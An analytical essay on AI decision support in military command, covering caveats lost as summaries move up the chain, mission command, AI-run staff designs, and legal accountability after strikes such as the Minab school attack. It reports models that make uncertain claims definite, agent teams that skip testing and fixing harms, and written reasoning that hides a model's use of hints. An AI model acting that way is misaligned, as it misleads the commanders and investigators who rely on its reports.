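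A headquarters can start collecting evidence sooner. CSET recommends that units record flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, much as the services already report accidents. Those records would be more useful if they included good advice that officers rejected as well as bad advice they followed. A staff could also plan one exercise in ten without AI and compare those plans from year to year. If they got worse, the commander would find out in training rather than when an enemy cut the network.

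## What happens to the chain of command when AI works at every level?

An exercise without AI shows how well one headquarters can plan alone. In a real operation, it would also depend on reports from other headquarters that use AI, so AI can shape a commander's decisions even if the commander never uses it.

### How a caveat gets lost

Suppose the brigade software predicts, from trucks heading to the rear, that the enemy battalion across the river will withdraw within two days. Its output includes the caveat that the trucks might only be evacuating the wounded. The brigade summarises this for the division, the division for the corps, the corps for the combatant command, and the combatant command for the minister. If each of the four summaries keeps the caveat 80 per cent of the time, the caveat has about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the minister. The prediction itself will probably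 reach the minister, because it is the main point of each summary.

People lose caveats too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies dropped caveats from the public version of their estimate of Iraq's weapons. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which media outlets exaggerated about 30 per cent of scientific findings. If four people in a chain each exaggerated at that rate, the original caution would reach the end only 24 per cent of the time, although a staff officer has less reason than a journalist to make a report exciting.

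Language models also tend to make claims more certain when they rewrite them. Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the medical sentences more certain after one rewriting and 40 per cent after five. If each rewriting had independently affected 20 per cent, the total would have been 67 per cent, so doubt may be lost more slowly than simple multiplication suggests. One possible reason is that many of the sentences expressed no doubt to begin with.

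*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested tasks closer to staff work. Three models summarised clinical notes for the next clinician or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, they kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the statements into definite ones, so "possible pneumonia" could become "pneumonia". Telling the models to preserve doubts did not fully prevent this.

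*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) found much smaller losses. Models rewrote briefs containing 12 facts six times in succession. A strong model kept at least 97 per cent of the facts, and all of them when told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. A very small model kept between 61 and 82 per cent, depending on the format. But Zeng's models had to repeat the whole brief, whereas military reports have to be shortened as they move up the chain, and caveats are easy to cut. The clinical results are therefore probably the better guide.

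There may also be more than four summaries, because a report can pass through several agents before it leaves a headquarters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a loss at handoff in all six models it covers. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) evaluates a system in which each transfer between agents lost or distorted information, and the final answers presented facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

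AI could also shorten the chain. If every headquarters can reach the same data, the combatant command's software can summarise the brigade's original report, and one summary that keeps a caveat 80 per cent of the time is much better than four in a row. But officers at the division and corps would no longer comment on the report, and one of them might know that the battalion it describes moves its trucks every night. A safer design would keep their comments, carry each caveat in a separate field that later summaries cannot alter, and label any prediction made by software. An army could measure how many caveats its own chain loses by planting 50 in brigade reports during an exercise and counting how many reach the top.

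### Two predictions about mission command

Reports go up the chain of command and orders come down. Under mission command, a corps commander might tell the colonel leading a brigade to be across the river by Friday so that a division can reach the road beyond, and let the colonel choose where to cross. The American strategist John Boyd compared this to a contract between superior and subordinate.

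Mission command goes back to Prussia's military reforms in the 19th century. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed it mainly because battles had become too spread out and too fast for one headquarters to direct. If generals delegated because they could not see or reach their units, technology that lets them do both might end the practice. In 1996 Robert Bateman predicted in the magazine *Armor* that mission command would disappear with the last company command that lacked digital equipment. On this view, a general with a live map will see a platoon halted at a river and order it forward, bypassing every officer in between.

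Others predict the opposite. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) imagine an infantry company in 2028. Its commander studies drone and satellite data and a predictive terrain model, spots the ground that protects the flank, and sends a platoon there. A captain who can do this has less need to wait for a brigade's intelligence section. The scene is fiction, so it shows only what the technology might allow.

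Earlier communications technology supported both centralized and delegated command. During the Crimean War, a telegraph cable across the Black Sea let the governments in London and Paris send instructions to generals whom messages had previously taken days to reach. In 1940, German commanders used radio to lead tank units from near the front and change plans as they went. In Vietnam, senior American officers circled in helicopters above a single company and told its captain by radio what to do. Which style of command radio supported depended on each army's habits and circumstances.

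Bateman's prediction has not come true in doctrine. The U.S. Army kept mission command as its approach in 2019, according to its *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. Practice may differ. The French Army has observed that some centralising digital tools, along with bureaucracy, can slow, paralyse or discourage subordinates' initiative.

With radio, a colonel in a helicopter could hover over only one company at a time, but AI software can monitor every company and draft orders for all of them. Superiors' lack of time to interfere used to protect junior officers, and AI weakens that protection. Enemy jamming also limits superiors' control. A company that has learned to wait for detailed orders will be helpless when the link fails, which is a strong argument for putting some AI on the company's own equipment and training the captain to act without headquarters.

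It isn't clear which effect will be stronger. In the research topics listed in Air University's *Mission Command*, the Army still asks how AI improves or degrades initiative and what risks it poses to trust between senior and subordinate commanders.

The weights that planning software uses to score options could also centralise command without anyone issuing a detailed order. If the corps sets these weights for every brigade, each colonel is still free to choose any option on the list, but the corps has in effect already ranked them. A corps commander is entitled to give such guidance, but should state it openly in the order.

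### More information up, less down

In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) want AI to support mission command by giving each level different amounts of information. In the first stage, condensation, software turns raw video, reports and sensor readings into structured databases that show how people, places and events are connected. In the second, distillation, agents search those databases for answers to the questions a commander has marked as critical. A battalion commander who would have received 40 updates about collapsed bridges instead gets one message saying that the main supply route is compromised and recommending another within four hours.

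Higher headquarters can see the full depth of the battlefield, while small units receive only what they need to carry out the commander's intent. Matei and Reed cite research on information overload, which found that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. They also recognise that seeing more may tempt senior commanders to micromanage.

Their arrangement could strengthen that temptation. A general who sees everything and a captain who sees one alert would struggle to practise mission command, because the captain lacks the information to disagree or to notice an opportunity the general has missed. In the fictional scene that opens their article, a Ukrainian captain requests a strike on the basis of a single alert about a suspected armoured column. The strike hits, and Matei and Reed present the captain's narrow view as an advantage. If the alert had been wrong,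 the captain would have had little to check it against. Units should be able to open the evidence behind an alert when they have the time and the connection.

The evidence for the model is also thin. Matei and Reed cite a simulation at the US Military Academy in which AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 11 minutes to 7.7. That result doesn't show whether condensed reports are accurate or whether junior officers take more initiative. Three of the four measures they propose concern the volume or speed of information. The fourth is users' trust, which they would track partly by how often people adopt the software's recommendations, so accepting bad recommendations would improve the score.

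### Three designs for a smaller staff

If AI agents do much of the summarizing and drafting, a headquarters may need fewer people or a different structure. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a CSIS study, argues that today's staffs still resemble Napoleon's and have grown too large and slow. Large command posts are also easy to find and hit, as Russia learned in Ukraine. The study proposes three replacements for the current staff structure, each based on the work of a sociologist.

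The networked staff keeps today's sections, such as intelligence and supply, but makes them smaller and gives each its own AI agent. The agents exchange information, and people review the agents' work. This arrangement could break down if an enemy cut the links between agents.

In the relational staff, several clusters of agents each run the whole planning process within seconds. One might plan a defence in depth while another plans an early artillery attack. A person, probably the commander, compares their plans. This design needs the fewest people and depends most on the commander's ability to ask good questions.

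The adaptive staff revises its plans continuously. A small team works with a planning agent that drafts plans, and operations agents adjust the drafts for supplies, readiness and enemy movements. The results go back to the team, and the cycle repeats. Plans may change faster than people can coordinate them, and commanders may be unable to trace where a recommendation came from.

To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history and American and Chinese doctrine into Donovan, the Scale AI system that later did poorly at the War College. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to assess how each staff would cope with three Chinese campaigns. The models then scored the designs, and experienced officers discussed the models' answers in three workshops of about ten people.

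| Chinese campaign | Adaptive | Relational | Networked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 4.07 | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Missile and other long-range strikes | 4.40 | 3.50 | 4.10 |
| Landing | 4.23 | 4.60 | 3.30 |
| Published overall score | 4.39 | 3.90 | 3.59 |

The adaptive staff came first overall. In the models' assessments, its feedback loops would let a force change plans quickly under attack, and it would give China no single set of headquarters to destroy. The relational staff scored highest in the landing scenario, where Jensen and Strohmeyer think coordinated human judgement may matter more. Yet the report's summary gives the adaptive staff the highest score in all scenarios, and in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) Jensen writes that it outperformed the others "in each case". The adaptive staff's overall score of 4.39 also looks wrong, because its three scenario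 scores average 4.23, and averaging the scenario scores for the other two staffs does give their published totals. It would still come first with 4.23.

A larger problem is that no officers or agents planned anything under the three designs, so the scores measure how language models rated descriptions. A design described as constantly adjusting to events will sound suited to a chaotic war. The differences in score were statistically significant, but the 90 scores for each design came from only three models, so the differences mainly show that the models had consistent preferences. The models did not score the existing kind of staff, so the results can't show whether any of the three designs would beat it. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and want years of experiments with competing staffs.

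The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the study, whose first recommendation is that the office run those experiments. Strohmeyer had led an earlier series of the experiments at the office and was a director at Scale AI when the study came out. These interests are another reason to want a test by people with no stake in the result, though they don't make the conclusions wrong. In such a test, an existing staff and a staff organised around each new design would plan against the same live opponent, and the organisers would cut the network halfway through.

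### One model in many headquarters

The relational staff is supposed to help the commander by producing competing plans, but clusters that run on the same model may share its mistakes. A brigade, its corps and the combatant command may also share those mistakes if they all use that model, and their agreement can then look like confirmation.

Suppose a staff thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy battalion will withdraw. Its software then interprets an ambiguous intercepted message as an order to pack up, a reading four times as likely if the battalion is leaving than if it is staying. The chance rises to 63 per cent. Software at the corps and the combatant command then interprets the message the same way. A planner who counts these two readings as independent evidence will raise the estimate to 87 per cent and then 96 per cent. But if all three levels used the same model on the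 same message, the second and third readings add almost nothing, and the estimate should stay at about 63 per cent.

Calling another headquarters used to be a reasonable way to check a report, because a different officer had read the original message. Now the same AI model may have interpreted it for both headquarters. The call is still useful if the caller asks what the other headquarters based its answer on. If the software links each judgement to its source and names the model that interpreted it, a planner can see when three agreeing reports about a battalion come from one intercept, and can send a drone to check.

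Software further up the chain is unlikely to repair the mistake. In another part of his experiment, Zeng replaced a person's name in a brief with a false one after the third rewriting. Three rewritings later, the false name was still there in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the format. This test used only the very small model, but a better one would have had the same difficulty, because nothing else in the brief showed that the name was wrong and somebody had to look outside it to find the error.

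With a shared model, the army has only one system to test, officers who change posts already know its weaknesses, and engineers who find a fault can correct it everywhere. Using different models would reduce the risk of identical mistakes, though their errors may still overlap, as with Hill and Blair's paired advisers. A sensible compromise is to share one model for routine work and have a separate team use another model and the original evidence to examine the few judgements on which a campaign depends.

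### When no agent owns the whole problem

Some officers would extend mission command to AI agents. Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, giving them a purpose, approving them for particular tasks and taking responsibility for the risk. Nichols, who runs dozens of agents on home computers as a hobby, admits that their abilities are uneven. In all six attempts, Claude Mythos Preview completed a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, yet it twice failed a task that takes ten seconds. A commander therefore can't assume that an agent trusted with hard jobs will manage the easy ones, as most captains would.

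Mission command also expects subordinates to deal with problems nobody assigned them if the mission requires it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to do this when they work in teams. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

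With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Testing a model alone, or on only one task, would not have predicted how its teams behaved.

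Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Psychologists have studied this tendency in bystanders at emergencies. The teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software, to notice harm and to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

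Agents planning the river crossing could fail in the same way. One picks artillery targets, another plans the supply routes and a third tracks where civilians are moving. Each may do its job correctly, yet the combined plan may still direct artillery fire onto a road full of refugees. Agent Network, which turns intelligence into options for combatant commanders, would face this risk on a larger scale if its agents divided the work this way.

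Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to give one agent the job of checking the whole product, with authority to change any part of it. A headquarters could give one officer, supported by an agent, the same job for the complete plan.

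The experiments used only Claude models and did not involve military planning. With the remedy, the software caught more sepsis cases, but more people received treatment and costs rose. An officer who checks the whole crossing plan may likewise delay it or send the artillery's targets back for changes. The corps commander has to decide in advance how much delay is acceptable, or the officer will have the job of protecting civilians without the authority to do it.

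## Who answers for a decision that AI advice shaped?

If AI advice contributes to a wrongful killing, people and states have to answer for it, because a court can't try software and an army can't discipline it. This is true even if an officer manages an AI agent as if it were a subordinate, as Nichols suggests.

People can answer for a decision in several ways, which often lead to different results. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US admitted a mistake and made payments to families. The military disciplined 16 people, some of whom lost their posts, but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

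Legal accountability covers states, which may owe reparations, and individuals, who may go to prison. Military discipline deals with neglected duties and often ends in a reprimand or a lost command. Political accountability means leaders explain themselves to legislators and voters, and may lose office. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, regardless of what any institution decides. For example, if the army punishes a captain for trusting a faulty map, an official who knew about the fault and kept quiet may deserve more blame than the captain.

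### The duty to check a target

The main legal rule on checking targets is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and refrain from attacks that they expect to harm civilians excessively. The US has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) treats the article as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

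"Feasible" roughly means practically possible in the circumstances. A brigade under fire at the river may have two minutes to check a mortar position. A staff planning to hit a building that has been on a target list for ten years can usually get a recent photograph. If an analyst needs two hours to re-check one such building, 50 analysts could re-check 1,000 of them in a 40-hour week. A command that spent years compiling its list will struggle to argue that this was not feasible.

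AI can make checking easier or harder. If software can compare ten years of satellite photographs overnight, a staff with that software has less excuse for trusting an old label. If the software produces targets faster than the staff can check them, the commander can slow down, so a commander who chose the pace can't easily cite it as the reason for not checking.

It's less clear how far up the chain of command the duty reaches. Switzerland once declared that these precautions bound only commanders of battalions and larger units, but later withdrew the declaration. Higher up, a combatant commander who orders the staff to destroy ammunition depots first has shaped dozens of attacks, but lawyers could argue over whether the commander "planned" any of them.

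### Intent and command responsibility

A state can break the law by failing to take precautions, even if no one has committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. The crime closest to a mistaken strike is intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects. An officer who sincerely believes that a school is a barracks lacks that intent, even if the belief is careless.

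Other courts have required less for a conviction. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people for reckless attacks on civilians, in which the attacker knew of the risk and took it anyway. By that standard, an officer who knows that the software's labels are often years out of date and fires without checking is much more likely to be convicted than one who had no reason to doubt them.

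Superiors can also be liable for crimes they did not order. In 1945 an American military commission convicted General Tomoyuki Yamashita of failing to control Japanese troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines, although he said that broken communications had kept him from knowing about them. To convict a military commander under the Rome Statute today, a prosecutor must show that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
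- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or report it;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

For a civilian superior, such as a defence minister, the prosecutor must show that the superior knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Just Security also applies that test to military commanders, which understates what the treaty requires of them.

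Software can't commit a crime, so it is not a subordinate in this sense. If an AI mislabels a building and everyone who handles the target honestly believes the label, there may be no underlying crime for which a superior could be liable. The general's own conduct still matters, and liability will usually depend on what he or she knew or should have known about the software's faults, and what he or she could have checked before approving the strike.

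Even without AI, a case against a superior is harder to prove when the superior is far from the troops. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They did so partly because they found that the trial judges had not properly considered how little a remote commander could do to investigate and punish troops abroad.

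Military courts can punish carelessness more easily. Article 92 of the US military's criminal code covers dereliction of duty. According to Just Security, a prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members, so it would not cover a civilian who maintained the database, an engineer at the software company or the minister who cut the checking staff.

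### When the information came from an AI

Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time. Lawyers often call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he thought Soviet forces were about to pursue him. They weren't, but in 1948 judges at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him. They convicted him of other crimes.

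The rule protects commanders who make honest mistakes, but not those who refuse to look at the information they have. When Britain joined the 1977 protocol, it declared that commanders must rely on information "reasonably available" to them, which can include information they have not read.

Suppose software shows the colonel at the river a 94 per cent probability that a warehouse holds ammunition. The software's files also contain a photograph from last week of children playing outside. The colonel could have opened the photograph with one click, but didn't know it existed. A court would probably want to know whether the screen gave any hint of conflicting evidence, how much time the colonel had, and what he or she had learned about the software's mistakes. If the screen gave no hint, the colonel may be innocent, and investigators should ask who decided what it would display.

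If the figure of 94 per cent is accurate, a commander who approves 200 such targets should expect about 12 of them to be misidentified. Each approval may rest on a reasonable belief about one building, but the policy as a whole will predictably kill people by mistake. The senior officer who decided that 94 per cent was good enough, and that nobody needed to check the targets again, may then have the most to explain.

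### One strike, three kinds of advice

Suppose a missile destroys that warehouse, which has become a shelter for displaced families, and kills 40 people. The targeting staff had time to look for a recent photograph and didn't. The strike is unlawful because they skipped a feasible precaution. The remaining question is how an AI's advice affects who else is at fault.

If the AI identified the warehouse as a depot, investigators can compare its label with the photographs and find out who approved it. They can also check whether the building was on any other target list. The officers can argue that they reasonably trusted the software, and its test results will help show whether that trust was reasonable.

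The AI might instead have advised the combatant commander to destroy ammunition depots before bridges. If the commander agreed and the staff picked 60 depots from an old list that included the warehouse, the advice could still have been sound. The commander would be at fault if they demanded all 60 strikes within a day, leaving no time to check them, or knew that the list was out of date. Otherwise, the serious mistake would have happened several echelons below.

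Or the AI might have advised the government to go to war because the invader was about to attack again. The cabinet agreed, and the missile hit the warehouse three weeks later. International law treats the decision to fight and the conduct of the fighting separately, so an army can commit an unlawful strike in a lawful war. The 40 people would be alive if the cabinet had decided otherwise, but the same is true of everyone else who died in the war, so that fact alone can't make the cabinet guilty of this strike.

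Causation also gets harder to prove. Suppose investigators somehow knew how likely a decision was with and without the AI's advice, and knew that the advice could only have made it more likely. The chance that the advice made the difference would then be the increase in likelihood divided by the likelihood with the advice.

| AI's advice | Chance of the decision without it | Chance with it | Chance that the advice made the difference |
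|---|---|---|---|
| "This warehouse is a depot" | 5% | 90% | 94% |
| "Destroy depots first" | 50% | 80% | 38% |
| "Open hostilities" | 60% | 70% | 14% |

These invented figures show how an adviser can matter a great deal without anyone being able to prove it. Raising the chance of war by ten percentage points is a very large effect, but in this example the cabinet would probably have gone to war anyway. In practice, nobody could fill in the bottom row, because the cabinet faces that crisis only once.

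### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attacks on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. According to Just Security, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016 and had public entrances, a painted sports field and a long-standing online presence.

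A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike on the school and had relied on outdated intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still classed the building as military, and officers at Central Command reportedly used the data without checking that it was current. Unnamed officials disclosed these findings. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, but that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

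No published official finding confirms that AI had a role in choosing the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the question in March. Officials had said that an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely. That month, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said that the site had probably been on a list that Central Command compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

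Later reporting suggested otherwise. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a September Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased review. They listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. The headline overstates this, because the Pentagon had published no such conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said AI had helped with targeting, but he was stating his belief rather than a finding.

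If AI played a role, more people might share the fault, such as whoever connected an old database to new software, but the officers would still have a duty to check. Another report may matter more in law. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to this effect. If that is true, the people who saw the alerts would find it harder to say they had no reason to doubt the data.

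In March, before that report, Just Security argued that the failure to check was hard to reconcile with the duty of precaution. It thought a war crime under the Rome Statute unlikely, for lack of intent, and dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. Amnesty International (2026) argued that under certain conditions the strike would amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack, which states must investigate as a war crime. By October a UN mission had also reported grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. Part of the answer depends on facts the Pentagon has not released, such as whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and those that reportedly followed.

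The political questions extend to more senior officials. President Trump first attributed the strike to Iran, which doesn't have the type of missile involved. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth had drastically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. That decision may be unrelated to any software, and no court is likely to try him for it, but legislators can ask what checks the military lost. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

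On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covered decision-support systems, accountability and the protection of civilians in general, so the hearing was not an inquiry into Minab. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. They told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

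Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could be a sensible response whatever caused the strike, since software can compare database entries with recent photographs for thousands of buildings.

### Does responsibility disappear?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that a learning machine may do things neither its maker nor its operator could predict. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He thought that if such a weapon committed an atrocity, it might be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and meaningless to blame the machine.

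An AI adviser leaves a smaller gap in responsibility, because a person still makes the decision. The colonel only has to know that the software might go wrong and check its advice, not predict how it will go wrong. The gap grows if the colonel has no real chance to check, or if many people each make a small, excusable mistake.

Responsibility for a mistake can be hard to assign even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought it wrong to hold the aircrew responsible for a target that others had chosen. It also thought senior leaders should not be pursued, because another agency had given them false information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six more. An AI system involves more people, such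 as the company that trained the model, the engineer who connected it to the data and the officer who set the confidence threshold, and each of them can blame someone else.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite outcome, in which one person takes all the blame. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. They did not charge Uber, which had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software drove. The driver was at fault, but so was a system that depended on a bored person's constant attention. A captain who approves an AI's targets all day could also take all the blame, because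 the captain's name would be on every approval while the people who chose the software and set the pace remained anonymous.

Many officers would reply that command already solves this problem, since a commander who delegates a task still answers for the result. The US Navy has sometimes applied this principle to senior officers. After two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017 and 17 sailors died, it removed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, who had been aboard neither ship. The Navy could remove him because it had lost confidence in him, without having to prove that he foresaw the collisions.

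The officers are right that a military can hold someone answerable even when no one is guilty of a crime. It could remove a general for adopting untested software, as a navy removed an admiral for his fleet's poor seamanship. But the rule works only if superiors enforce it, and they may prefer to punish the captain. It also doesn't apply to the company that supplied the software, or to a head of government, who has no commander to answer to.

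### Advice to start a war

Leaders who decide to go to war usually face only political accountability. The ICC can prosecute leaders for the crime of aggression, but only for a manifest violation of the UN Charter. It can't try leaders of states outside the court, such as the US, for aggression unless the UN Security Council refers the case, and the US can veto a referral. The crime also applies only to people in a position to control or direct a state's actions, which would almost never include an official who configured the cabinet's AI adviser.

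Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, think more attention should go to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They distinguish integrators from developers, who build the system, and users, who take its advice. Integrators have to tell developers what the system is for and teach users what its output means. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and forget the integrators.

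Müller and colleagues give the example of the Battle of Midway in 1942. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they broadcast a false report that the island was short of water. The Japanese then signalled that AF was short of water. They attribute this to poor integration. Even if a code is mathematically strong, somebody has to teach its users not to keep repeating the same codeword for a place.

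They think integrating AI into decisions about war is even harder. A code has a clear purpose, and it has failed if the enemy reads the message, but leaders who ask an AI for "the right advice" may not know exactly what they want from it. If a government attacks first because an AI interpreted troop movements as preparation for an invasion, it's almost impossible to prove the AI wrong, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the attack.

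This is too pessimistic about the separate claims within the advice. Nobody can know what would have happened without the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but inspectors searched the country afterwards and established that it had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Once archives open or prisoners talk, people may also be able to check an AI's claim that the enemy had moved fuel to the border, or that its leader had signed an order to attack. Advisers should therefore have to state such claims separately from the recommendation to fight.

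An inquiry also needs records of what leaders thought. In 2016, 13 years after the invasion, Britain's Iraq Inquiry found that the government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. The inquiry could trace how Tony Blair reached his decision to go to war partly because officials had kept minutes and memos, including his private notes to President Bush. A prime minister who works through such a decision with a chatbot may leave no comparable record unless somebody saves the conversation.

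Müller and colleagues say that AI used in these decisions should arguably undergo the legal review that states must give new weapons under the 1977 protocol. They admit that this would be difficult because nobody can fully predict what such a system will do. The review also fits awkwardly, because it covers means and methods of fighting, not advice on whether to fight. It could still require a government to record, before a crisis, who configured the system and what they told ministers about its limits.

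### What records would prove

A log of prompts and outputs records what someone asked an AI, the reply and the time of each. For the warehouse, it could prove that the colonel's screen showed a warning about old data, but not that the colonel read it, so the log should also record which files the colonel opened. Investigators would need the exact version of the model, its instructions and its source documents to repeat the request with the photograph of the children included. They should do this many times, because the answers can vary. The results would show what the AI would have advised, but investigators still wouldn't know what a general or cabinet would have done without it.

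Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the military to preserve the model's written reasoning in a form that people can read. That would give investigators leads, but the written reasoning can omit things that influenced the advice. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. Newer models' written reasoning may omit less, but investigators should not treat it as a reliable account of how a model reached its advice.

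A commander's own reasons, written before anyone knows the result, are better evidence of fault. For a target, the commander could write one sentence naming the evidence that supports it apart from the AI's output. But an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day will soon paste in the same sentence each time, or have the AI write it. Senior leaders make far fewer decisions of this weight and have time to write a page on each. Ministers could also write down their estimate of the chance of an enemy attack before and after reading the AI's advice. If three ministers' estimates rose from 40 to 75 per cent, a later inquiry would have direct evidence that the advice influenced them, which a log of the AI's output cannot provide.

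Incident reports help prove what a commander should have known. One mislabelled warehouse might look like bad luck, but after a dozen reports of the same fault, a general would find it hard to call another case unforeseeable. But people report fewer mistakes if the reports can end their careers. Civil aviation deals with this by protecting pilots who promptly report certain unintentional errors. An army could do the same for the person who files a report, while recording which senior officers received it and what they did.

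Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also designate one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, so that people couldn't shift the blame to each other. But a captain who can't slow the pace, reject the software or order another drone flight would only be a scapegoat chosen in advance. The person named should be the most junior officer with the power to do all three, which may mean a colonel or a general.

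Suppliers have evidence that the military lacks, such as failed tests and complaints from other customers. Contracts could require them to report known faults, keep old versions of a model available for investigators and announce changes before making them. American law already gives suppliers one reason to report dangers. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a company that builds military equipment to the government's precise specifications can escape liability for a faulty design, but only if it warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It's unclear how judges would apply this to a language model, because nobody can specify every answer precisely. A dated warning would still show whether the company or the headquarters knew of the fault first.

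This evidence has limited value if only the organisation under investigation can see it. Much of it will be secret, and the Minab inquiry remained unpublished for months even though officials were willing to describe it anonymously. The system could send a sealed copy of its logs, at the time of each decision, to an inspector or a legislative committee with the necessary clearance. The recipient could then open it after a serious incident without the commander's permission.

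## What limits exist or have been proposed, and would they hold?

Limits on AI are meant to prevent wrongful strikes, whereas records help investigators after one has happened. Most current limits cover weapons or the final decision to use nuclear arms. Few cover AI that only gives advice, and none of the main ones depends on the rank of the person it advises.

### What American rules cover

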